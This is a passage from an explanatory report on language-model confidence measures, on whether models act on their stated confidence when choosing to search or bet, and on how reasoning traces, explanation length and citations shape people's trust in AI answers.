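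No measure of confidence worked best everywhere. For GPT-OSS-20B, measures based on token probabilities beat a random choice of questions, while stated confidence was often worse than random. For Qwen3-32B, the best signal was the probability of "True" when the model judged its own answer. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, no measure consistently beat random choice. An overseer using such a gate has to test the confidence measure on the specific model.

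Adding a gate can also change how reliable an answer is at a given level of confidence. Direct answers above the threshold stay the same, so a map fitted on direct answers still works for them. But the model now reasons only about questions on which it was unsure, which are probably harder than average. A map fitted when it reasoned about every question may therefore overstate the reliability of the reasoned answers, so the overseer should refit that map with the gate in place.

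One could instead let the model choose the method, but models often don't act on the confidence they state. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models trivia questions and measured their confidence. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the same questions and offered a search tool, telling the models that it was reliable and to use it only if unsure.

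A consistent model would search more often the less confident it was. On a scale where 1 means perfectly consistent and 0 means no relation, most models scored in between, and some combinations of model and confidence measure scored about 0. Models frequently failed to search even when their confidence was close to zero. An overseer therefore can't assume that a model that chose not to search knew the answer.

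Pal and colleagues found the same problem when models bet on forecasting questions. Each model bet on the side it had called more likely at most 79% of the time, although most handled a simple coin-toss bet correctly. Across all the experiments, better calibration was only weakly related to acting consistently, with an average correlation of 0.17. With seven models, all from 2024 and 2025, that figure is very rough. But it suggests that whoever runs the system should set the rule for searching and measure the result, rather than assume that a calibrated model will search when it should.

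### When the overseer is a person

Many people who use AI have no calibration data and see no probability attached to an answer, so they judge the answer by its text. That text looks different for each method. Recall may produce one sentence, while reasoning may produce a page of argument and search may produce a list of citations. People may therefore already apply different trust rules to different methods, based on how the answers look.

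The length of an explanation alone affects how much people trust an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*) showed 301 participants answers with explanations from three models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models' token-based confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with about 0.59 to 0.60 for people reading the models' ordinary explanations.

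In another experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanation and how sure it sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Long reasoning could likewise make people trust an answer more, whether or not it improved the answer. Steyvers and Peters suggest that people without expertise in the subject are especially likely to rely on such surface features.

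*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested actual reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. Groups of 25 high-school graduates were given science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them to solve, along with AI answers, half of which were right. The last column is calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
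|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right. The table supports a milder conclusion, since showing the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by only 2. People who saw it still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Arguments for and against were the only addition that noticeably lowered acceptance of wrong answers, but each group judged only about 100 of them, so the 6-point difference could easily be chance.

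Citations can also raise trust without good reason. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask ChatGPT their own questions and rate the replies, which had zero, one or five citations. People trusted replies with citations more, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. Random links left over from other people's questions also raised trust, though less than relevant citations did.

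Even the relevant citations didn't show how ChatGPT had reached its answer, because the researchers' software found them afterward by searching Google for pages that matched the answer. People hovered over a citation to see its address in fewer than 10% of the replies that had one. When they did, they tended to trust the reply less, perhaps because they already doubted it.

In ordinary use, AI assistants often give no source that a user could check. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 exchanges. Among the replies that made a checkable claim or recommendation and got a response, 31.9% invoked research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% gave a web address. Users questioned or disputed 28.7% of these replies in their next message. The records don't show who followed a link or looked the matter up elsewhere, so the true rate of checking is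 unknown.

Sources can still help when people can check them. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an earlier study in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources that people could verify reduced their reliance on wrong ones. This result needn't conflict with the experiment on random citations, which measured how much people said they trusted an answer, not whether they accepted false ones. The result suggests showing the passage that supports an answer, not just a numbered link to a page.

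People also benefit somewhat from being told how confident the model is. Steyvers and colleagues simulated a system that used cautious wording when the model's own confidence was low and firm wording when it was high. People's estimates of whether the model was right became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But on the multiple-choice questions, where people also chose an answer themselves, their choices did not become more accurate. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. They could see that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to replace it. A warning of low confidence is therefore most useful to someone who can check the answer or pass it to a person who can.
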